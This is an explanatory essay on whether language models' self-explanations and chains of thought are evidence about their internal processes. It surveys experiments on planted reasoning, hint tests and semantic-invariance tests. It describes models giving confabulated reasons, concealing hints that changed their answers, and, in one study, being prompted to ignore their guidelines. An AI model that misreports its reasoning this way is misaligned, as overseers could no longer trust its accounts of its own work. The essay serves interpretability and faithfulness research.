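# Whether inconsistent model self-explanations are usable evidence about internal processes

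## What is a model's self-explanation, and what would make it evidence?

A self-explanation is any text in which a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, explains why it did something or describes what is going on inside it. Examples include reasons given for an answer, reasoning written out before an answer, and descriptions of the model's own condition, such as "I am not certain about this". Developers, safety researchers and ordinary users rely on such texts because the computation inside a model is very hard to read directly. But the texts often contradict one another or what the model goes on to do, and it is not obvious what, if anything, they reveal about the computation.

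In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to name the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and more than 99 percent of the answers included Albert Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, stating that it must avoid Einstein because he is a human and it hates humans. Across fifty questions of this type, each with one name that the models had almost always included, they now included that name in only 8 to 26 percent of their lists.

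When asked why Einstein was missing, the model gave different reasons in separate runs. In one it said that he overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention, in another that he had mostly finished his work before the twentieth century (in fact, he published his first famous papers in 1905), and in a third that the list aimed at a diversity of fields. The researchers knew what they had changed, so they could see that none of these was the reason they had planted. A user in an ordinary conversation has only the stated reasons, and has to decide what they show about how the model arrived at its list.

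### How a model comes to talk about itself

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is why the model continued from the inserted sentence as it would from its own words. The model computes the probabilities through a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer turns the vectors of numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The computation happens in these activations, which the user doesn't see.

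When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs the same procedure again on a longer text. In the usual design, the computation for a later token can draw on activations from earlier positions, so there is a path from the original process to the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) therefore seem too quick to conclude, in *From Plausible to Actionable*, that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. But only experiments can settle whether a model uses that path.

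The program that picks the tokens usually draws them at random, according to the model's probabilities. At a temperature setting of 0 it always takes the most probable token, at 1 it follows the probabilities unchanged, and at settings in between it favours the likelier tokens. Hao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4 and drew 100 answers per question from each model in each condition. A single early token can constrain everything after it, since an explanation that opens with "I focused on" has to go on to name a focus. So a model can give two different explanations of the same answer because the program drew different tokens for the explanation, even though nothing differed in how the model reached the answer.

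Training determines which self-descriptions a model is likely to produce. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of mostly human text, in which people often explain themselves. This gives the model what Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a playbook for acting like an introspective agent, whether or not it is one. Developers then fine-tune the network on a much smaller set of example dialogues, and usually adjust it afterwards towards answers that human judges prefer. The judges see the text but not the network's activations, so they approve a sentence about the model's inner state for how it reads.

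*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced the phrase "as an AI language model" to the example dialogues for OLMo 2, a small open model, where it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens. The phrase never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When prompted to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25.

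This OLMo 2 model has about one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, so the figures may not carry over to them, but there are signs that the pattern does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its description of the intended character of Anthropic's model Claude directly shapes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, as quoted in the forum post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, connects that model's frequent hedging about its experiences with training data on this uncertainty. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "gaming problem" for the general difficulty that markers of mental life stop being reliable when the training text contains so many of them. This difficulty applies to denials of an inner life as well as claims to have one.

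### Three kinds of self-explanation

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. In the Einstein case, it begins by noting that the user wants five scientists, then goes through the usual candidates. The text is presented as a description of how the model is reaching its answer. It can also affect that answer, because the model's later tokens depend on its earlier ones. Without this influence, the inserted sentence could not have changed the list.

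A post-hoc explanation is an account of an answer, requested after the model has given that answer. The remark that Einstein overshadows the others is an example. Such an explanation is presented as a description of a past event. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) obtains these explanations with a prompt that tells the model to copy a short answer from a passage and then add one to three sentences on why the answer follows. It uses a separate prompt to elicit the chain of thought. The order matters because asking for reasons first can change the answer. In an experiment on housing preferences, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), between a fifth and more than a third of the models' choices changed when they were asked for a rationale first. An investigator who asks for reasons first may therefore get an explanation of a different decision from the one the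 model would otherwise have made.

A state report is a claim about the model's present internal condition. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment in which four leading models rated how aversive an impossible task was on a seven-point scale. The ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after the models used a tool whose wording suggested relief but which did nothing for the task. The paper treats this drop as a failure, on the ground that a faithful report would not have changed. That inference is reasonable if the ratings describe the task, but weaker if they describe the model's condition, because the tool's wording is input that alters the model's activations and may have changed the condition being rated.

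### Faithful, plausible, accurate, grounded

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes mostly from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg took the distinction from earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and argued that the field kept blurring it. People who rate explanations can measure only plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the harm, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They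 also expected every explanation to be an approximation that loses something, so they called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

Nobody can compare an explanation directly with the model's internal process, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Calling an explanation "unfaithful" therefore means little without naming the test it failed. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) notes that even a model whose behaviour fits its explanation may have reached the answer by another internal path.

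A model's report about itself can be true without being evidence that the model introspected. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models share. The description is correct, but the model gives it because developers trained it to, and a model with a different design would presumably have given the same description after the same training and been wrong. Lindsey's criteria for introspection include both accuracy and grounding. A report is accurate if it is true, and grounded if it depends causally on the thing it describes, so that a different internal state would have produced a different report.

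Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, make the same distinction, but use "faithfulness" for what Lindsey calls accuracy. They trained a model to choose products on behalf of fictional characters, each with hidden weights for attributes such as noise and price. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to state the weights, which it had not been trained to do. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights correlated with those behind its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had become accurate, but to find out whether they had also become grounded, Atkinson and colleagues had to look inside the network for a common cause of the choices and the reports.

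A self-explanation can also lack grounding because there was no internal process to report. In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated* reports that Grok variously said it had accused Israel of genocide, had posted something inappropriate, or had never been offline. VICE quoted Musk as saying that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". The cause lay outside the model, so even a correct answer would have been based on a guess or hearsay.

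### When a report counts as evidence

It is tempting to conclude that an ungrounded or false report is worthless, but that does not follow. A report is evidence for a hypothesis if the report is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Written as a ratio, with H for the hypothesis:

P(report | H) / P(report | not H)

A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means that the report makes no difference. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, credits this principle, the law of likelihood, to the philosopher Ian Hacking, and adds that Hacking later doubted whether a given ratio represents the same strength of evidence in every application. The ratio is therefore a safer guide to the direction of the evidence than to its exact strength.

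The Einstein experiment supplies half of the numbers. In one version the planted reason was milder, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Averaged over the fifty questions, the largest Qwen model gave this planted reason 70.9 percent of the time. Suppose it would give the same reason in 1 percent of cases without the planting. (This figure is invented. Hao and colleagues could hardly have measured it, because the model almost never omits the name without the planted sentence.) Giving the reason then has a ratio of about 71 in favour of the hypothesis that the planted reason was at work. Failure to give it has a ratio of 29.1 to 99, or roughly 0.3, which is mild evidence against. When the planted reason was about hating humans, the smallest model gave it in only 1 percent of cases. Its failure to give that reason is almost equally probable with or without the planted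 sentence, and so is almost no evidence either way.

A false statement can also be evidence, as a symptom can. A feverish patient who says a warm room is freezing is wrong about the room, but the complaint is a good reason to take their temperature. Similarly, a model that really applied a rule about dates would have little reason to leave Einstein out, so its false claim that his work predates the twentieth century suggests that something else led it to omit him. Šekrst writes, "A report is data, and what the report says is a hypothesis." The same words can be evidence on one question and not on another. In her measurements, first-person talk of being an AI appeared in 1.8 percent of OLMo 2's sampled continuations before fine-tuning and 31.1 percent after it, so such talk favours the hypothesis that a model has been fine-tuned by a likelihood ratio of about 17. But a trained denial of consciousness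 has a ratio of 1 on whether the model is conscious if training would have produced the denial either way. Šekrst does not claim that it would have, because a complete history of a sentence's wording does not rule out some further contribution from an internal state.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* treats explanations as objects in need of validation and not "evidence in themselves". This looks like the opposite view, but the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the ratio also depends on information from outside the report. Someone has to find out how often the model produces such a report when the hypothesis holds and how often when it does not before anyone can know how much weight the report deserves.

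The standard a self-report must meet depends on how an investigator wants to use it. Describing a mechanism is the most demanding use, because the report must be accurate about the internal process, and must also be grounded in that process if investigators are to rely on later reports. Prediction is less demanding. *Self-CTRL* (2026) considers a model that states how it handles requests involving discrimination, and treats the statement as meaningful only if it predicts what the model does with an actual request. A report could pass this test without describing any internal step correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme case in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights, even though the highlights would misrepresent the system's reasoning every time. *An Empirical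 Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about real models that propose edits to a text that would change their own decision. It finds that the edits are useful behavioural evidence of what a model relies on, but do not directly show its reasoning.

A report can also give an investigator something to test. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend self-explanations for auditing and debugging, but warn that acting on an unfaithful one is unsafe. That warning applies much less to testing a report, because a wrong lead wastes only one experiment. For example, if the model says it chose the list of scientists to cover a diversity of fields, an investigator can leave its earlier reasoning in place and ask for the five greatest physicists instead. If the model still omits Einstein, diversity of fields was not the reason it left him out.

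## What can be learned when the explanation changes from one asking to the next?

Asking again is the easiest way to check a self-explanation, because it requires no access to the model's activations. An explanation can change for several reasons, some of which are compatible with informative reports, so a difference between the first and second explanations does not show that the model has no information about why it answered as it did.

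Suppose a model reads a patient's record, reasons briefly, rates the risk of a heart attack as high and then names the main reason for its rating. In ten runs on the same record, it names the patient's age seven times and cholesterol three times.

### Why the explanation might change

Age may have driven the rating in every run, while random token sampling sometimes produced a wrong explanation. In that case, changing the age in the record should change the rating, while changing the cholesterol should not. The variation should also shrink as the temperature falls, but this is a weak test because a low temperature makes an invented explanation just as repeatable as a true one. The two explanations also may not conflict. If both factors contributed to the rating, each explanation is partly correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people also give different but valid explanations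 of the same decision.

The model may instead be confabulating, which means giving a sincere-sounding explanation based on what is plausible, without access to the real cause. Age and cholesterol are both well-known risk factors, so a model could name them without any information about what caused its rating. The proportion of explanations naming each one would then depend on how plausible it sounds for such a patient, and would stay the same if an investigator changed what drove the rating. A second model that saw only the record and the rating should give roughly the same mix of reasons.

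The model may also have reached the rating in different ways. In some runs it might have reasoned from the date of birth and in others from the blood tests, and each explanation could be right about its own run. But any real difference in mechanism has to begin with the drawn tokens, because the model computes the same activations from identical text, apart from tiny numerical differences. If the model gives a one-word rating with no reasoning before it, nearly the same computation produces the rating in all ten runs, so the different explanations cannot each be describing a different cause.

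However, two seemingly interchangeable questions about the same fact can engage different mechanisms. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* recounts an example that Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, discussed with MIT Technology Review. Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that names pizza as the best food on page 5 and pasta on page 17, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

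Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes or no when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) responded when the colour suited the fruit, and others when it did not. When the researchers weakened the signal for yellow going into these heads and strengthened the one for red, the answer changed from yes to no. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

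These results support Batson's main point, that a model can judge a statement without first producing its own answer. But they do not show that the two mechanisms are unconnected, which is how The Decoder describes them. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so different judgements can share components, and Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. The comparison with a book is also imperfect, because a model that answers twice in one conversation computes its second answer from a text that includes the first. For the heart patient, "Was it the patient's age?" may engage a different mechanism from "What was the main reason?". If so, the answers should disagree consistently, with each form of the question tending to get the same answer whenever it is asked.

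Rewording a request for an explanation can change the explanation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It compared explanations of the same decision under different prompts, including counterfactual explanations, which propose changes to the records that would reverse the decision. The explanations were very similar in some cases but often disagreed. If wording is the cause, explanations should differ more between phrasings than between repeated runs of one phrasing. An investigator therefore needs several runs of each phrasing to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise.

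Finally, a question can alter the state it asks about, as when a request for a numerical rating disturbs the condition being rated. Perez and Long (2023) raise a larger version of this problem in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, warning that training a model to introspect could create, destroy or alter the states that investigators want to learn about. If asking a question changes the model's state, its reports should depend on the order of the questions, and the first report could be right even though later ones differ. Investigators can check for this by copying the conversation and putting each question to a separate copy, which psychologists cannot do with people.

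### What the counts can show

Seven mentions of age out of ten look like evidence that age was the cause, but this depends on what the model would have said otherwise. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that age drove the rating in every run, that each report is right 80 percent of the time, and that every wrong report names cholesterol. The probability of exactly seven mentions of age is then:

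120 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.201

A confabulator that chose evenly between age and cholesterol would name age in exactly seven of ten runs with a probability of 120 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.117, where 120 is the number of ways to choose seven runs out of ten. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.7 in favour of the view that age was the cause and the reports mostly reflect it. But a confabulator that named age 70 percent of the time would produce the same split with a probability of about 0.267, which lowers the ratio to about 0.75 and makes the split slight evidence for confabulation.

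Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem. If 70 of 100 explanations mention age, the ratio is about 224 against the even-handed confabulator, but about 0.06 against the one that favours age. An investigator who wrongly assumed an even-handed confabulator would grow more confident in the wrong conclusion as the explanations accumulated.

Investigators therefore need to know what a model without access to the cause would say. Perez and Long propose a way to find this out for reports of morally significant states such as consciousness. They would train one model to answer both ordinary factual questions and questions that may benefit from introspection, such as "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?". They would train a control model on the factual questions and on versions of the others that need no introspection, such as a question about average accuracy in general.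 They would then compare how likely the two models are to report the state. For the heart patient, an easier control is to show a different model the record and the rating and ask it for the most likely reason. This is less exact, because the second model may tend to explain things differently.

Even a perfect control would leave one ambiguity. If age had a 70 percent chance of driving the rating in each run, cholesterol drove it otherwise, and every report was correct, the probability of seven mentions of age would be about 0.267, the same as for the confabulator that favours age. Counting mentions cannot separate these two cases, however many runs there are, so the investigator has to know which explanation came from which run.

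### Matching each report to its run

Suppose that the investigator does know this for 100 runs, and that age drove the rating in 70 of them and cholesterol in 30. Three models with different habits would give these results on average:

| How the model reports | Names age when age was the cause | Names age when cholesterol was the cause | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly every time | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 100 |
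| At random, favouring age 70 percent of the time | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 58 |
| Always names age | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70 |

The model that always names age is consistent, and it is right more often than the one that reports at random. But its report would have been the same whichever cause was at work, so it carries no information about what varied between the runs. It could still be evidence about something that did not vary, such as age generally mattering to the model. The model that reports correctly contradicts itself from run to run, and those changes let an investigator tell the runs apart.

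This implies a test. The investigator lets the cause vary between runs, establishes what it was in each run without relying on the report, and checks whether the report varies with it. The relevant ratio is:

P(names age | age was the cause) / P(names age | cholesterol was the cause)

The ratio is 1 for both the random reporter (0.7 to 0.7) and the one that always names age (1 to 1). The test measures grounding rather than accuracy. A model that said "cholesterol" whenever age was the cause and "age" whenever cholesterol was would be wrong in every run, but an investigator who knew this pattern could infer the cause correctly every time.

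The difficult part is knowing the cause. The safest approach is for the investigator to set the cause at random in each run, because a cause that varies on its own may vary together with something else that affects the report. The planted reasons for leaving out Einstein are an intervention of this kind. But if the planted cause is visible in the text, an outside reader could name it too. To show that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that such a reader lacks, the investigator has to change the cause without changing the visible text.

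### Consistency as a test of faithfulness

Most checks on self-explanations look only for consistency. Perez and Long treat consistency across contexts as a basic requirement for self-reports, but add that contradictory reports may each be true in their own context. The requirement should therefore apply only when the thing being reported has stayed the same.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) check an explanation against the model's later behaviour. In their main example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate with a biology degree for a senior software job. When the user asks for a small edit to the résumé that would change the answer to yes, the model replaces the degree with one in computer science. The researchers then submit the edited résumé in a new conversation, so that the earlier request cannot influence the answer. The answer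 is yes, so the explanation passes the check.

Madsen and colleagues also tested explanations in which the model lists the words it needs for a decision, or blanks them out. An explanation passes if the model can no longer decide once those words are removed. The results varied across five models and four tasks. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, the proposed edits did best for Llama 2, the lists of words for Mistral and the blanked-out texts for Falcon 40B. With the largest Llama 2 model, the edits worked only on this task, and the lists worked only on two others. They concluded that self-explanations should not be trusted in general.

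Madsen and colleagues regard a failed check as less informative than a passed one, because another prompt or another sample might have produced a faithful explanation. This is true if the question is what the model can do. For a user with a single explanation, a failure is more serious, because the model's claim that an edit would reverse its decision was false. They acknowledge that a model might also pass without any access to its own decision process, by imitating human judgements well. For example, information that employers prefer computer science degrees for software jobs is enough for a model both to propose the edit to a résumé and to accept the edited version. They would still call that explanation faithful.

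Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests comparing only a model's outputs measure whether those outputs agree with each other, rather than whether the explanation is faithful. Agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since answers and explanations that agree may still come from separate internal processes. A model might also produce contradictory answers by the same process. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several existing tests on the same eleven models and five tasks, the results differed widely, which would be surprising if the tests all measured faithfulness.

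One of these tests, by Atanasova and colleagues, inserts words into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. But the insertion may have made the model rely on a different part of the input. An explanation that names only that part would then be incomplete rather than made up.

The objection is convincing if the aim is to learn about mechanisms. It also applies to attempts to train models to explain themselves better. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models on explanations built with a separate method for estimating which word mattered most to an answer. Measured faithfulness generally improved, with some evidence of improvement on unfamiliar tasks. The models may have learned either to report their own processing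 or to identify which words usually matter, and a consistency test cannot distinguish these possibilities. The difference may not matter for prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that self-explanations help with prediction, although some are highly misleading.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that they describe as a small step towards the model's internals. It estimates how much each token of the input contributes to the answer, and how much it contributes to the explanation. The contribution φⱼ of token j is a Shapley value, which researchers estimate by hiding different parts of the input and recording how the output changes. They then divide it by the total size of all N contributions:

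rⱼ = φⱼ / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φ_N|)

Because an explanation has many tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank average the size of each input word's share of influence over them. The more closely the shares for the answer and the explanation match, the higher the score. If the patient's age contributed heavily to the rating but hardly at all to the explanation, the score would be low. This is more informative than comparing outputs, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. For example, an explanation that mentions cholesterol only to dismiss it would rely on a word that had little effect on the rating. Parcalabescu and Frank describe their score as a measure of self-consistency.

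Just as passing a test is not enough to establish that an explanation is faithful, failing one may not be enough to rule it out. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which alter the input rest on three assumptions, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that do not hold for language models. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This is hard to apply when the same model can give different answers and explanations to an identical prompt. Another is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a model's answer, so inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model.

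The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. This assumption fails when a language model uses what it learned in training to fill in what is missing. For example, a model may still classify a text as positive or negative after a researcher removes every word that expresses a feeling. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that computer-written test inputs may contain patterns that let a model pass the test without revealing its reasoning.

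They conclude that existing methods of this type are unsuitable for self-explanations. But randomness and sensitivity to wording are mainly arguments against relying on one run and one edit. Suppose that removing an irrelevant comma changes the heart-risk rating in 10 of 100 runs, and removing the age changes it in 60. The rating is unstable, but the comparison still shows that the age matters. The assumption that the inputs are independent is a harder problem, because repeating the test does not help. If the record also mentions that the patient retired in 2009, the model may infer the age after the investigator deletes it. The rating would then stay the same even though it was based on age, and a correct explanation would fail the test.

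### Changing something that should not matter

An experimenter can also change the wording a model sees while keeping its situation the same, and check whether its reports change. Stefan Szeider calls this semantic invariance testing in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, the study with the tool described as offering relief. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and returned a new requirement each time. The models were not told that the task was impossible. With every action, they had to describe their state in a few words and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

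According to its description, the relief tool would clear internal caches and return the system to a neutral state. A model that used it got a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, the models had a tool that only reported that all services were running. Szeider ran each model ten times in each condition at temperature 0, and compared the rating at each use of the tool with the rating at the next action. The runs still differed because the error messages came in random order.

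Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the relief tool, with falls ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. GPT-5.1's ratings had less room to fall because they averaged only about 2 when it used the tool. After the neutral tool, ratings fell by between 0 and 0.57. The models chose when to use the tools, so if they used the relief tool when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings might have fallen afterwards anyway. The fall beyond that of the neutral tool was 0.87 points across the four models, which is a better estimate of the effect of the wording than 1.17. For GPT-5.1 alone, the difference could have been due to chance. The models' short descriptions of their states became slightly more positive, but this could also have been chance.

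In further experiments, Szeider tested the effects of the tool's description and the message it sent back separately. The relief description with a plainer message lowered the ratings by 1.29, about as much as in the original experiment. The original message with a plainer description had no effect on GPT-5.1, but lowered the ratings by 0.63 for Grok, 0.90 for Opus and 1.61 for Gemini. He concludes that the description was the main cause, but the separation was incomplete because even the plainer versions mentioned resetting the processing state.

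He also tested whether the models were simply treating the description as an instruction. In this version, the prompt told them to rate only their progress on the task and to ignore the tool's language about strain. Grok's ratings still fell by 1.12 points after it used the tool, and Gemini's fell by 2.41 (1.71 as a plain average over all uses). Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

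Szeider accepts that the description may have changed the models' internal states, so that the lower ratings were correct, as when a patient takes a sugar pill and really feels less pain. He also considers that the states may have stayed the same and the models merely produced text that suited a story about relief. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but he argues that the ratings are unreliable evidence about the task either way.

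The version with the extra instruction supports this conclusion best. It told the models to rate only their progress, which was always zero, so the ratings should not have fallen. Gemini's and Grok's ratings fell anyway, so these models failed to report what the prompt asked for, whatever was happening inside them. To decide between the two readings, an investigator would need to measure the internal state without relying on the rating and check whether it also changes after the model uses the tool.

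### How stable are reports of experience?

Sampling from a model normally produces some variation, so the instability of a state report means little without a comparison. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, provide one for reports of subjective experience. They gave a Gemini model a prompt from earlier work by Berg and colleagues that directs a model to attend to its own processing, then asked about its experience. They also asked philosophical questions with no settled answer, such as whether free will exists, and questions with checkable answers, such as the derivative of a function. They asked four questions of each type, each in 30 new conversations at a temperature of 0.7.

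A language model reduced each answer to a short claim, and a separate program turned the claim into a vector that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, and lower when they diverge. Balani and Panda averaged it over all 435 pairs of answers to each question:

instability = 1 − average cosine similarity

The average instability was 0.343 for questions about the model's experience, 0.192 for the philosophical questions and 0.105 for the questions with checkable answers. The paper states that the three groups do not overlap, but one question about computer code scored 0.187, slightly more than the 0.181 for the philosophical question about free will. The questions about experience were clearly separate from the other two groups, and their lowest score was 0.295.

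The lack of a checkable answer therefore doesn't by itself explain why the reports of experience varied so much. The philosophical answers also show that stability is weak evidence of access to the truth. The model gave similar answers about free will in 30 conversations, presumably because of its training, but this doesn't mean it had found out whether free will exists.

Balani and Panda list several possible causes of the extra variation. The model may be less settled on an answer about its experience, its answers may be more sensitive to random sampling, or there may be more plausible ways to phrase them. Their measure cannot fully separate these causes, because two vectors can differ when the answers contradict each other or when they express the same claim in different words. The study covers only one family of models at one temperature.

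The opening exchange could also have caused the instability. Only the questions about experience came after an opening prompt, and the model's reply to that prompt could differ in each conversation. The 30 answers to each of these questions may have followed 30 different texts, while the answers to a philosophical question all followed the same text. To find out whether the subject or the opening exchange was the cause, the researchers would have to ask the philosophical questions after the same opening prompt, and the questions about experience without it.

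## Does the written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the text can help produce the answer it explains. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) analysed 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. They found that about 21.7 percent used it in methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text did not match the model's actual reasoning. They consider the text useful for communication and monitoring, but neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

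Researchers have two main ways to test whether a written chain of thought matches the process that produced the answer. Hint tests check whether something that influenced the answer appears in the reasoning, and causal tests check whether the reasoning influenced the answer. A chain of thought can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a model may work out its answer through the steps it writes but leave out something that influenced which answer it reached.

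### Planting a hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure for a hint test. A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, say C. The researcher then picks one of the other options at random, say A, and repeats the question, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The researcher keeps only the cases where the model switches to A. For each of these, a judge (usually another language model) checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor's view. The result is the percentage of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

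Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this type of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the 2023 paper found that features such as a positional pattern in the example answers changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train "reasoning models" that write at length before answering. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that these models mention hints significantly more often than other models do.

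Reasoning models still leave out many of the hints that change their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six types of hint, including a professor's opinion, metadata listing the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

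Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions, 300 from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and 198 from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported.

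Some of that difference may come from how the reasoning was judged. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three methods on the same 10,276 answers that had changed to match the hint. The first searched the reasoning for set phrases. The second added a panel of three language models for cases where the search found nothing. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged every case. The table gives the percentage of cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

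| Model | Phrase search | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by the search and panel, but seventh by Claude's judgement. The results differed most when the hint was a professor's opinion. The search and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3 percent of these cases, and Claude found one in 53.9 percent. Only the search and panel counted the reasoning as faithful in 883 cases, while only Claude did in 2. The phrase search looks for any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. If a model notes the professor's view, says it will work the problem out independently and then argues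 for the professor's option, its chain of thought would pass the phrase search but might not pass Claude's check.

Neither standard is simply the correct one. The looser one shows whether a reader could have learned that the hint was there, and the stricter one shows whether the text presents the hint as a reason. Young's results make it unsafe to compare percentages from studies that used different judges, including his own figure for DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier 39 percent. (The studies also used different prompts and versions of the model.)

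A hint test can also count cases where the hint's content had no influence. If a model is about equally likely to choose either of two options, a small change to the prompt may be enough to switch its answer, and the new answer may happen to be the hinted one. Leaving the hint out of the reasoning would then be accurate.

### What an unmentioned hint means

If the hint did cause the switch, the reasoning left out something that mattered, but the rest of it may still be true. The professor's opinion might lead the model to examine option A first, find an argument for it and choose A because of that argument. The written argument would then be part of how the model reached its answer, but not all of it.

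Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, because a network carries out many computations in parallel and no short piece of prose could list them all. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which left the hint out of their reasoning for at least 80 percent of the switched answers. In one of several further tests on these apparently unfaithful chains of thought, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. Llama-3.2-3B then changed its answer in roughly 20 to 40 percent of the cases with the professor hint, and the other two models generally did so in fewer than 20 percent. On this test, some of the reasoning that seemed unfaithful had affected the answer, but most of it had not.

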